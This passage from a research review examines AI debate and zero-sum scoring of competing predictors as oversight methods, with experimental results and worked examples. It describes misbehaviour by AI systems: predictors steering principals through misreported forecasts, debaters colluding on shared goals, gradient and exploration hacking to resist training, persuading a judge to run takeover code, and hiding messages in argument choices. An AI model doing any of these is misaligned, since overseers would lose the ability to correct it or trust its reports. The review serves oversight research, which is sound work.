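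The results also leave it unclear what the zero-sum payoff contributes. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, so both could be right or both wrong, and nobody trained the models on the outcomes. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. At least on these tasks, a judge could benefit from a capable second opinion without a contest. The experiment doesn't show whether critics would stay honest if developers trained them on the judge's verdicts.

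People may benefit from debate for a different reason. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 people across five experimental conditions. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, one true and one false.

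People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 percent correct, a statistically significant gain. Those who read a consultancy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which wasn't a significant change. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before reading and 53 after. In a group of that size, 57.6 percent is hard to distinguish from the 50 percent expected from guessing. The debate group also started below 50 percent, so even random changes of mind would have raised its accuracy somewhat.

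Carro and colleagues first tested each language model as a judge using its existing knowledge. They then instructed it to adopt either a true or a false belief about the topic, which brought its starting accuracy close to 50 percent.

| Judge | Own knowledge: before | After debate | Assigned belief: before | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
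| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |

The paper's title is broader than these figures support. GPT-5.2 improved significantly when using its own knowledge, as did GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro when given a belief. Claude Sonnet 4's decline wasn't statistically significant. The clearest failure was in a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent when using its own knowledge.

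The models in the table were also far more accurate at the start than people were after a debate. They had probably already learned many of the facts, so the debaters could give them little new information. The results with assigned beliefs are harder to interpret, because the models had instructions both to answer from a given perspective and to abandon it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept its false belief might have been following the first instruction.

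Together, the experiments suggest that debate works best when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and can present it in a form the judge can check. Debate helps little if the judge is as capable as the debaters or too weak to use their arguments. The tasks and formats differ too much across experiments to say how strong or weak a judge can be before debate stops being useful.

A principal can reduce the damage from a poor judge by acting only on confident verdicts and otherwise waiting or looking for other evidence. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, keeping only the verdicts that people gave with at least 75 percent confidence left 65 percent of the questions and raised accuracy to 94 percent. In a pooled sample from Carro and colleagues' harder experiment, the same threshold raised accuracy from 61.3 to 74.0 percent, so about one in four of the confident verdicts was still wrong.

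### When both sides can persuade

Khan and colleagues found that in consultancy, as one might expect, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. To make a model more persuasive, they generated several arguments and selected the one that another model rated most convincing. Like the judge, that other model couldn't see the story. A consultant that always persuaded the judge would leave the judge right only half the time, because the researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time.

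In debates, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They gave each model one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The difference between the two ratings determines how often the honest side should win when a model debates a copy of itself.

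If the honest side's Elo rating is g points higher than its opponent's, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^(−g/400)). That is 64 percent for a 100-point advantage and 76 percent for 200 points. If both ratings rise by 300 points, g stays the same and so does the judge's accuracy. Persuasive skill that helps both sides equally cancels out, much as the gain from steering the outcome does between competing predictors.

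The two sides' improvements cancel less reliably in debate, because the payoff doesn't make them equal. If the honest side starts 200 points ahead and gains 200 while the dishonest side gains 300, its lead shrinks to 100 points and the judge's accuracy falls from 76 to 64 percent. Khan and colleagues found instead that the honest side's advantage grew as the debaters improved. Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for the honest side, but it didn't grow consistently with skill, and stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy only modestly.

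These advantages may be partly due to training, because the debaters in both studies had learned to be honest through human feedback and may have been unusually bad at defending falsehoods. The judge also chose between two answers, one of which was always correct. In an ordinary dispute both answers may be wrong, and two persuasive debaters could keep the judge focused on which answer is better.

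Training debaters to win is a more direct test of whether truth keeps its advantage. Carro and colleagues describe two such studies from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker model as the judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A team led by Kenton found that debate training led to less reward hacking than standard training on another model's ratings. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers intended.

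## Equal ability, shared knowledge and shared mistakes

Zero-sum competition and debate both need evenly matched opponents. Competing predictors need the same knowledge because the gain from steering the principal cancels only if both forecast the resulting outcome equally well. Debaters need enough skill to expose each other's false claims. Using two copies of one model is the easiest way to match opponents, but copies tend to make the same mistakes.

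### When one predictor knows more than its rival

In the running example, action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. Suppose X knows both probabilities, while its rival knows neither and always reports 0.5. The principal averages the two forecasts for each action. Hudson proved this rule sound for two predictors with the same knowledge.

| X's report for action 1 | Average for action 1 | Average for action 2 | Action taken | X's expected payoff |
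|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 2 | +0.131 |

If X reports honestly, the principal takes action 1, to which both predictors gave 0.5, so X scores zero. If X instead reports 0.2 for action 1, the principal takes action 2, which X forecast correctly and its rival didn't. X's expected log score is then −0.562 and the rival's is −0.693, so X gains 0.131 by misreporting, while the principal's chance of success halves.

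A lone predictor would gain the same amount from this lie. A rival that always reports 0.5 gets a log score of −0.693 whatever happens, so subtracting its score changes X's score by the same amount after every action and does not change X's incentive to steer.

X gains less when its rival is better informed, but it still gains something. Suppose the rival knows the truth about action 1 and reports 0.3 for action 2, which is only slightly too high. X can still get the principal to take action 2 by reporting 0.04 for action 1, but X gains only about 0.006. The rival's error is a fifth of its previous size, and X's gain is about a twentieth of what it was.

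The lie has also become riskier. If the principal took action 1, X would lose about 0.94, so even a 1 percent chance of that would make the lie unprofitable. Against the ignorant rival, lying was profitable unless that chance exceeded 37 percent. Small gaps in knowledge may therefore do little harm if the principal is somewhat unpredictable.

An example from the original 2023 proposal helps show that the optimistic rule can fail too. Two predictors forecast how a user will rate films. One tailors its forecasts to the user. The other does much the same, except that it always predicts with certainty that the user will give *Pulp Fiction* a zero. The first predictor does best when the user watches *Pulp Fiction*, because the second is wrong about that film.

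For example, suppose the user either likes a film or doesn't, and the predictors receive Brier scores. Both correctly estimate that the user has a 90 percent chance of liking a certain comedy. The chance for *Pulp Fiction* is really 50 percent, but the first predictor reports 91, so an optimistic user picks it over the comedy. That forecast has an expected squared error of 0.42, compared with 0.50 for the rival's forecast of zero. The first predictor therefore gains 0.08 by leading the user to choose a film they are much less likely to enjoy. A rival with the correct estimate would have reported 50 percent and won, with an expected error of 0.25.

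#### Why private information is hard to handle

Hudson spent much of the project looking for rules that would keep predictors honest when each knows something the other doesn't, and came to doubt that such rules exist. The main obstacle is that a predictor's forecast about an action counts only if the principal takes that action, and the principal's choice reveals something about what the rival reported.

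Suppose X's evidence gives a bypass a 60 percent chance of success. Y has also seen a traffic survey, and will forecast 80 percent if the survey was favourable and 40 percent if it wasn't. X considers both survey results equally likely. If the city builds the bypass only when Y forecasts 80 percent, X's forecast counts only when the survey was favourable. X therefore does best by reporting 80 percent, although its own evidence supports 60. If the city treated X's forecast as independent support for the bypass, it would count the survey twice.

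Hudson conjectures that predictors could reach the same well-informed beliefs by repeatedly publishing forecasts and learning from each other's. But nobody has ruled out that a predictor might publish a misleading forecast early on so that its rival makes a larger mistake later.

Training the predictors together might also keep their knowledge similar, since each would lose points wherever it predicted less accurately than a competitor. Each would then have difficulty identifying where it had an advantage worth exploiting. Hudson regards this as a stopgap and doesn't expect it to work for sufficiently powerful models.

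### When the stronger debater has the false side

Unequal knowledge is less of a problem in debate, because a debater that knows more can win by telling the judge what it knows. Unequal skill is more dangerous. Suppose that defending the truth is worth 100 Elo points, so the honest side wins 64 percent of debates between equally skilled opponents. If the dishonest side is the better debater by 200 points, and the two effects add up, the honest side wins only 36 percent.

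Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied mismatches of this kind by modelling oversight as a game between a weaker, trusted system and a stronger, untrusted one. They fitted curves relating general ability to performance in four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a game about backdoors in code and a wargame. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed with a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability. The success rate was 51.7 percent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for the other games. The rates fell when the systems under oversight were stronger.

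A debater assigned the true answer may not believe it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater sincerely convinced of a falsehood could defend it as effectively as its opponent defends the truth. The researchers recorded the models' beliefs before the debates and found that the models were more persuasive when defending those beliefs, which helps the true answer only if the beliefs are correct.

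The same experiments suggest how both debaters could come to argue for false answers. Models tended to prefer positions that suited the judge's described persona over those that matched their own beliefs. If both debaters say what they expect the judge to like, or both are mistaken, one of them still wins, and training rewards a false answer. A debater could prevent this by telling the truth, but only if it knows the truth and can persuade the judge.

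Some debate protocols do not assume equal ability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a doubly-efficient version that lets an honest debater beat an opponent with unlimited computing power, but only on arguments written out in full.

Prover-estimator debate requires the estimator to have a slight advantage over the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues first fix the prover's strategy, then construct an estimator to match it by repeatedly playing the prover against itself. If developers let the prover improve faster than the estimator, they would lose the protocol's guarantee.

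The paper compares the estimator to a code reviewer. Reviewers often can't find a bug by reading, but they can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the tests are missing or unconvincing, the reviewer can withhold approval without knowing what is wrong. A reviewer with much less skill than the programmer might misjudge where to look, or approve tests that miss the fault.

### Doing without an opponent

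*How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, objects to the assumptions that both debaters are equally able and that one of them is truthful. It replaces the opponent with random checks on a single system. This method needs an answer that is robust to a small fraction of wrong human judgements.

Suppose an AI system claims that a long contract is acceptable, based on 10,000 judgements about individual passages, and the conclusion would survive errors in up to 1 percent of them. In one version of the method, the check works as follows:

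1. The system lists all 10,000 judgements and sends the judge a cryptographic fingerprint of the list. This is a short code that stops the system from changing the list later.
2. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the listed judgements lead to the claimed conclusion.
3. The judge picks 200 of the judgements at random. The system reveals them, and people answer the same questions themselves.
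4. If any answer differs from the list, the judge rejects the claim.

If more than 1 percent of the listed judgements are wrong, 200 checks will miss all of them at most 13 percent of the time, and 500 checks less than 1 percent of the time. The number of checks needed depends on what share of the judgements can be wrong without changing the conclusion, not on the contract's length, so a contract with ten million judgements would need no more checks.

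This version protects only against systems that can't break the cryptography. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give a version that protects against systems with unlimited computing power, but it takes more rounds and more work from the judge.

Another method works for judgements or records that follow a low-degree polynomial, a relatively simple algebraic formula. Two different formulas of this kind agree at very few points, so comparing the system's claims with the source at one random point almost always exposes a lie. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no evidence that human judgement has this structure.

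Some arguments are too fragile for random checks. If the verdict on the contract depends on a single passage, 200 random checks out of a possible 10,000 have only a 2 percent chance of including it. A capable opponent could point to that passage. *How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-system method can be efficient for every calculation that relies on outside judgements. The principal can do without the opponent only by requiring more robust arguments.

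Principals could make some arguments more robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Nobody has yet measured how many real tasks would qualify, and the paper reports no experiments. The judge also needs a description of the procedure that the system should follow, even if the judge could never carry it out, so the method wouldn't cover tasks that people can't describe.

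### Two copies of one model

Using two copies of a model solves much of the problem of unequal ability. The 2023 proposal favoured predictors that share most of their training, because training a second model from scratch would roughly double the cost. According to the proposal, this scheme needs similar models, although similarity is a worry in other schemes that set models against each other.

One suggestion was to give two instances of the same model slightly different inputs. For example, a developer could randomly change 10 of a user's 1,000 film ratings before each instance makes its forecast, so that neither has a predictable advantage. But a small change to the input might change the forecast abruptly, and a predictor that predicted this could distort its reports.

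Even if the copies don't cooperate, they may both be wrong about the same thing. Suppose both predict that action 2 has a 60 percent chance of success, when the true chance is 25 percent. The principal takes action 2, and both copies score zero after the subtraction. Either copy could gain if it alone corrected its forecast, but neither detects the error.

The principal can at least catch this mistake by recording each predictor's own score as well as the difference, because action 2 will fail far more often than forecast. A mistake in the other direction can stay hidden. If both copies give action 1 only a 10 percent chance of success, the principal takes action 2, sees that the forecasts for it are accurate, and never learns that action 1 was twice as good. If a rival reported the true figure of 50 percent, an optimistic principal would act on it and the rival would gain about 0.51, but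 a copy of the same model would have no reason to report that figure.

In debate, a shared mistake goes unchallenged. If both copies believe that a bridge design is safe, neither has a flaw to point out. Developers could tell one copy to argue that the design is dangerous, but arguing against their own beliefs tends to make models less persuasive. The judge would probably approve the design, and no score would reveal the error unless the bridge failed.

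#### Different models, similar errors

Using models from different companies may help less than one would expect. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

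That figure exaggerates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so chance in the outcome of a question affects every model's error on it. If two forecasters correctly gave every toss of a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors would have a correlation of 1. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is clearer evidence of a shared mistake.

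*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a more direct measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models with the same developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise finds that more capable models make more similar errors, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If that trend continues, the strongest models will be the least able to catch each other's mistakes.

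### Ten copies in a market and in a discussion

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much copies of a model add to each other's judgement. The main tests used ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from 2024. The copies bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

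The correlation between the copies' errors was 0.70. N forecasters with an error correlation of ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and two would be equivalent to about 1.2. Adding more copies can't raise the figure above 1/0.70, or about 1.43. Markets of 5 to 40 copies were right 66.0 to 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy.

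The correlation fell to 0.40 between models from four different families, so ten such forecasters would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

Part of the similarity comes from training on preferences. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In the Tulu 3 family, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model. TruthfulQA may inflate all these correlations, because models learn the same misconceptions from similar text.

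Copies of the same predictor suit Hudson's scheme well, but they give the principal little more than one opinion. Predictors with different knowledge would give a real second opinion, but each could gain by steering the principal towards the actions it understood better. Debate avoids this trade-off because it can use debaters with different knowledge, as long as they are about equally skilled.

Begin and colleagues also compared the market with a discussion among the same ten agents, some of which were told to oppose whichever answer they thought was true. The percentages show how often each group reached the right answer.

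| Honest agents | Adversaries | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better when at least half of the agents were honest, and the market did better when most were adversaries. But each figure comes from only three to five trials of 50 questions, and the margins of error overlap in every row except the last. The paper lists the accuracy of a market with no adversaries as 67.6 percent in one table and 68.0 percent in another, so the effect of a single adversary is unclear.

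The agents in this experiment debated without a judge. They gave their answers and reasons, read each other's, and answered again. Elasky and colleagues treat such discussions, which typically end in a majority vote, as a separate method from debate before a judge. Nine adversaries can outvote one honest agent however good its argument is, but a judge could still side with that agent.

The market may have worked better with many adversaries because agents carried their winnings from one question to the next. Agents that bet on wrong answers lost money and so had less influence on later prices, while agents in the discussion could keep misleading the others without penalty.

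Begin and colleagues let the adversaries skip bets if the market already favoured the truth strongly enough. Accuracy with nine adversaries rose from 58.4 to 75.2 percent. The adversaries declined 44 percent of their bets. The market improved because they stayed out of it, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker. The researchers call the result an upper bound because the agents were overconfident and placed unusually large bets.

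The market also differed from Hudson's scheme in that its agents traded in turn, could see the current price, followed a fixed betting rule and were not trained to maximise their winnings. No bet could change the answer to a TruthfulQA question or decide which action someone took, so the agents had nothing to gain from steering. A test of zero-sum competition between unequal predictors would need forecasts that determine which action the principal tries.

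## Collusion, outside goals and choices the score leaves open

If two systems' payoffs always add up to zero, no agreement between them can raise both. Two predictors or two debaters therefore need some other reason to collude. They might share a goal that the score doesn't measure, have learned different substitutes for the reward, or disagree so much about the facts that both expect to win the same bet. A system with a goal of its own may not need a partner, because both schemes leave it some choices that don't lower its score.

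### How exact opponents could both gain

Researchers discussing debate online in 2020 considered several examples, including one in which each debater wants as much voltage as possible in a wire inside its own circuitry. The judge rewards the winner by sending one volt down its wire. The debaters are opponents only as long as the judge's switch is the sole source of current. Both would do better if they persuaded the judge to connect both wires to a high-voltage supply.

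Training might also teach the debaters different substitutes for the reward. Suppose the judge presses a button when Alice wins, and during training this always closes an electrical circuit. Alice might learn the goal of getting the button pressed, while Bob learns the goal of keeping current out of the circuit. These goals conflict in every training debate, so they behave like perfect opponents. But if they can persuade the judge to cut the wire and then press the button, both achieve their goals. If both had learned goals about the button, or both about the current, they would have remained opponents, even if the designers intended neither goal.

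Systems with exactly opposite goals can still cooperate if they disagree about the facts. If Alice thinks a sweet is chocolate, and Bob, who wishes her harm, thinks it is poison, both will be happy for her to eat it. Two debaters who disagreed about a physical constant could help to build a device that measures it and picks the winner based on the result. Suppose Alice and Bob are the debaters, and a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. If Alice thinks she has a 70 percent chance of winning this way and Bob thinks she has only a 40 percent chance, she expects to score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and he expects to score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Their expected scores add up to 0.6, even though their actual scores will add up to zero.

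Competing predictors could cause this kind of harm without colluding. Suppose X and Y both give a tunnel a 75 percent chance of success. X gives a bypass 70 percent and Y gives it 40, and neither revises its estimate after learning the other's. Both consider the tunnel better, but if the city builds it, their identical forecasts earn each of them a score of zero. If X claims 76 percent for the bypass, an optimistic city builds the bypass instead. Under the Brier score, X expects to gain about 0.09, because it thinks its own forecast is 6 points off and Y's is 30. Y expects to gain about 0.13, because it thinks X's forecast is 36 points off. Neither has any reason to stop the city from building what both consider the worse project.

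Copies of one model mostly avoid this problem because they share beliefs, but they could collude without communicating. The argument that joint lying breaks down assumes that a predictor can change its own report while its rival's stays the same. A predictor that follows causal decision theory reasons this way, because it judges a choice only by what the choice causes. A copy might instead reason that the other copy will make the same forecast it does. It would then expect a score of zero whatever it reported, so the score would give it no reason to tell the truth. Hudson considers it an open problem how to ensure that models reason causally and continue to do so.

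One participant in the 2020 discussion separated three problems that these examples tend to mix together:

- The systems should want only to win, and should try to win only through what they say. A single AI adviser could also seize control of its reward, so designers shouldn't count on an opponent to prevent this.
- The debaters should try to convince the judge that their own answer is better, instead of arranging a joint reward or overwhelming the judge. An opponent can help here, but only if the payoff stays zero-sum, which is why penalties for inconclusive debates are risky.
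- The arguments that win should lead to safe and useful answers. Most discussion of debate is about this problem.

### Opponents who both endanger the judge

Two debaters can be dangerous even if they never cooperate. In *The “AI Debate” Debate* (2020), Michael Cohen worries that a debater could win by persuading the judge to run a program that seizes control of the world and then declares that debater the winner. The game would still be zero-sum, since only one debater can win this way and the other loses, but the payoffs don't count the harm to everyone else.

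On the hopeful view, each debater would block the other's attacks. If one tried to send a radio signal to the outside world, the other could jam it, and if one tried to manipulate the judge, the other could warn them. But Cohen compares the debaters to two basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides. The balls may collide, but if both keep shooting and the shot isn't too hard, one will probably score. The disagreement is over whether blocking an attack is as easy as making one, and nobody has tested that with systems capable of such attacks.

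Cohen proposes shutting the judge in a sealed room and ending the debate when the judge leaves. Code that the judge runs afterwards can't change a verdict that is already final, so a debater gains nothing by asking for it. This works only if the verdict is the debater's only goal. A debater with another reason to get the code run would still try to persuade the judge to run it.

### What training would correct

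A common reply is that training would gradually remove any collusion. A predictor that distorts its forecasts to help a rival scores worse than it could, and gradient-based training moves it towards forecasts that score better. To keep colluding regularly, the model would have to behave in a way that stopped training from correcting it (gradient hacking). In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of what it tries, it could avoid trying behaviour that would score better (exploration hacking). Either would require the model to understand its own training fairly well.

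This reply is about average behaviour. If two debaters colluded in one debate out of 100,000, and one of them lost a full point each time, its average payoff would fall by only 0.00001. Training also would not correct the debaters who learned about the finger and the current, because both of their goals fit the reward perfectly until someone cut the wire. It also does not correct choices that leave the score unchanged.

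Keeping the systems apart wouldn't rule out coordination either, because copies of one model can arrive at the same choice without communicating.

### Coalitions that make predictors more honest

With three or more predictors, some can gain together at another's expense. This can help the scheme, because a coalition can correct a mistake that no predictor can correct alone. Hudson found that such mistakes may persist when the principal averages three or more forecasts.

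In the earlier case, action 1 succeeds 90 percent of the time and action 2 succeeds 80 percent of the time, but all three predictors give action 1 only 10 percent. Suppose X and Y agree to report the true 90 percent for action 1 and to understate action 2 at 50 percent. The averages become 63 percent for action 1 and 60 percent for action 2, so the principal takes action 1. Under the log score, X and Y each gain about 0.88, and the third predictor, Z, loses about 1.76. X and Y had to lie about action 2 to get the better action chosen, but the lie doesn't affect their scores because the principal doesn't take action 2.

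X and Y's combined payoff is the average of their proper scores minus Z's score, so as a pair they gain only by being more accurate than Z about the action taken, just as a single predictor would. If Z reports the truth, they have nothing to gain by colluding against it. The three can't all gain together, because their payoffs add up to zero.

In the December 2024 version of the paper, Hudson turns this into a theorem about strong equilibria, in which no group of predictors can change its reports so that at least one member gains and none loses. If the principal averages the forecasts and the principal's preferences satisfy independence, every strong equilibrium leads to the best action and honest forecasts for that action, for any number of predictors. The AAAI version mentions this result only in a remark. Like the main theorem, the result assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities.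 A coalition that knew more than the others about one action would have the usual incentive to steer the principal towards it.

### An even or odd number of debaters

Even a tiny shared interest among debaters can decide the result. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) models several AI systems that know which of two answers to a question is correct and advise a person who doesn't. The systems choose their answers in turn, and each sees the earlier choices. If they all agree, the person has to accept their answer. Otherwise, each system presents one piece of evidence for its own answer in every round. The person counts the evidence without asking why the systems selected it, picks the better-supported answer, and then randomly picks a winner from the systems that chose it.

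Exactly one system wins, so the systems' chances of winning always add up to one. Sornwanee then gives every system a slight preference for the person getting the answer wrong. The evidence for the true answer is also slightly stronger than the evidence for the false one.

With two systems, both tell the truth. The first does so because, if it lied, the second could give the true answer and win outright, since the slightly stronger evidence would break the tie. The second then agrees because contradicting the first would mean losing.

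With three systems, all of them lie. Suppose the first two have given different answers. Whichever side the third joins will win by two to one, and the third will have a one-half chance of being the winner. Since its chance is the same either way, its ill will leads it to choose the false answer. The second system can predict this, so if the first tells the truth, the second contradicts it and gets a one-half chance of winning instead of one third. The first can predict that it would then lose, so it lies, and the other two give the same false answer.

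The same pattern holds for larger groups, and it reverses if both small effects point the other way.

| Evidence for the truth | Attitude to the person | Even number of systems | Odd number of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly stronger | Slight ill will | All truthful | All false |
| Slightly weaker | Slight goodwill | All false | All truthful |

These results come from a short theoretical preprint with no experiments, and they depend on strong assumptions. Every system must reason perfectly about what the later ones will do, and the debate must last long enough for the evidence to outweigh the person's initial opinion. For n systems, the difference in the strength of the evidence must be less than 1/n of an ordinary piece of evidence, and the ill will or goodwill must be worth less than 1/n² of a win. To choose a safe number of debaters, a designer would also need to know which row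 of the table applied. The three-system example is more useful as a warning that when the contest leaves a system with two equally good options, a very weak preference can decide between them.

### What a predictor can choose for free

Zero-sum scoring makes predictors indifferent to which action the principal takes. This removes the reward for steering the principal's choice, but it doesn't penalise a predictor that steers it for reasons of its own. A model with its own goal can look for forecasts that serve that goal without lowering its score. Models without such goals may tell the truth, and one of the people behind the original 2023 proposal thought they probably would.

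#### Vaguely described actions

If someone asks how much they would enjoy pizza or a burger for lunch, the forecast for "a burger" can influence which restaurant they choose, because several sell burgers. Hudson describes a professor who asks about nearby restaurants without saying what they would order. If the predictor says the professor won't enjoy a restaurant, the professor may order something cheap there, which makes the forecast come true.

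Suppose a professor who expects a bad meal orders the cheap dish and has a 20 percent chance of enjoying it, while one who expects a good meal orders the best dish and has an 80 percent chance. A forecast of either 20 or 80 percent would be accurate once the professor heard it. But if both predictors predicted 20 percent, either could win by switching to 80, because an optimistic professor would then order the best dish.

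A rival predictor therefore protects the professor from a needlessly pessimistic forecast, but not when two results look equally good. Two burgers might have the same expected rating but come from different companies, and a predictor that favoured one company could steer the professor to its burger without losing points. The professor can limit this by naming the restaurant and then the dish, since each detail leaves less for the forecast to influence.

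#### Rejected actions

Nobody scores the forecasts for actions that the principal rejects. In the running example, the true figure for action 2 was 25 percent, but a predictor could report anything between about 8 and 50 percent. A predictor with the goal of sending money to the firm behind action 2 could report 45 percent. An optimistic city would still take action 1, but it might pay the firm to keep action 2 ready as a backup.

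Predictors also have little reason to study actions they expect the principal to reject. Someone choosing between chocolate ice cream, strawberry ice cream and mud would probably get a careless forecast about the mud. This is harmless for mud, but a predictor might dismiss a good plan just as quickly if it looked unpromising at first.

#### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

When a principal asks for a single unconditional forecast, the predictors have a much more dangerous choice. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent all come true once depositors read them. Hudson has studied zero-sum scoring for such forecasts. One designated predictor publishes its forecast first. The others read it and then submit their own, which stay secret until the outcome is known.

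This arrangement removes a lone predictor's incentive to exaggerate. If the designated predictor publishes 97 percent, making the run about 94 percent likely, a rival can report 94 percent and expect to gain about 0.015 at its expense under the log score. The designated predictor can avoid an expected loss only by publishing a forecast that matches the probability it produces. Hudson proves that if at least one such forecast exists, all the predictors report the same one in every equilibrium, and their expected scores are the same whichever one it is.

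But it matters a great deal to the depositors whether the forecast is 10 or 90 percent. A designated predictor with any interest in the bank's failure can publish 90 percent without penalty. Its rivals will score zero either way, so they gain nothing by objecting. Hudson doesn't consider it a reliable defence to hope that people will act to prevent bad outcomes and so stop alarming forecasts from coming true.

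Choosing at random which forecast to publish can make matters worse. Suppose both predictors report 10 percent, the newspaper tosses a coin to decide whose forecast to print, and X switches to 75 percent. If the newspaper prints X's forecast, the run becomes about 77 percent likely, and X gains about 0.45 under the Brier score because its rival reported 10 percent. If it prints the rival's forecast, the chance of a run stays at 10 percent and X loses about 0.42. On average, X gains about 0.014 from a switch that could cause a run. Hudson proves that any forecast could become unstable in this way, depending on how the public reacts, except possibly one that gives every outcome the same probability.

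### What a debater can choose to say

A debater can often win with any of several true arguments, and the verdict doesn't determine which one it uses. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove that the bridge is unsafe using only evidence that points to poor maintenance. Every statement is true and the verdict is correct, but the judge also forms an opinion about what caused the damage, which wasn't the question being debated.

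A simpler example is a system that has to find any marked entry in a long list. Suppose both halves of the list contain equally many marked entries. The system could search mostly in the first half to signal "yes" and mostly in the second half to signal "no". It would always return a marked entry, but the entry's position would carry a hidden message.

#### How much a debater can signal without losing

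Holland and colleagues measure this freedom in the version of doubly-efficient debate that handles uncertain judgements. At each step, Alice states the probability that the next entry in the record is a 1 rather than a 0, and the entry is then drawn with that probability. Bob can challenge any probability that seems wrong. Alice also knows the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question, and she raises all her probabilities by a small amount Δ if the answer is yes and lowers them by Δ if it is no. Someone who knew the honest probabilities and read enough of the record could work out the answer.

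How far Alice can shift the probabilities depends on K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. If K is 1, she can shift each one by just under 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points, and her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the agreed procedure would support her claim. If she shifts them by 1/300, her chance of winning against an honest Bob is at most about 51 percent, because he will often challenge her at the first step.

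The small shifts add up over a long debate. Holland and colleagues prove that the information in the record grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until the hidden question is settled. With a shift of 1/2,400, that product reaches 1 after about 5.8 million steps. A debate of a few hundred steps would therefore reveal very little in this way, unless Bob interrupted it with a challenge. A challenge would show the judge one of Alice's exact figures, which alone could give away the answer.

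#### Checking for a consistent slant

The researchers also propose a partial remedy that lets Bob challenge a run of recent steps if Alice's probabilities lean in one direction, even when each is close enough to pass individually. In their theorem, an honest Alice with the right answer still wins at least 60 percent of the time, while an Alice who makes large enough shifts wins less than 1 percent of the time. Longer runs expose smaller shifts. With K equal to 1, Bob would need a run of 256 steps to catch a shift of 1/2,400.

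The judge would then have to check every step in the run. If each step involved a human judgement, this would take about 11 billion human answers under the published formula. The check also detects only a lean in one direction, so Alice might evade it by raising some probabilities and lowering others in a pattern her intended reader knew.

Holland and colleagues measure the information in the record, not its effect on the judge's beliefs. Revealing the hidden answer may even be useful, since a city would probably want to know that poor maintenance had damaged its bridge. The danger is greater if the debater misleads the judge about the cause or passes messages to another AI system that reads the record.

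A debater using ordinary language has far more freedom than Alice does in this model, because it chooses which facts to mention, in what order and with what emphasis. Its opponent will correct a slanted account if that might change the verdict. But if the bridge is clearly unsafe, an opponent who knows that a flood caused most of the damage can't win by saying so.

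## Ways to combine prediction and debate

Several researchers have proposed combining prediction and debate so that each makes up for the other's weakness. Predictors gain nothing by explaining their forecasts, while debaters have a strong incentive to explain but are scored only by the judge. In prover-estimator debate, one side already reports probabilities, although these are ultimately scored against human judgement. The other combinations differ mainly in what determines the score, and most are still theoretical.

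### Debating how to read a forecast

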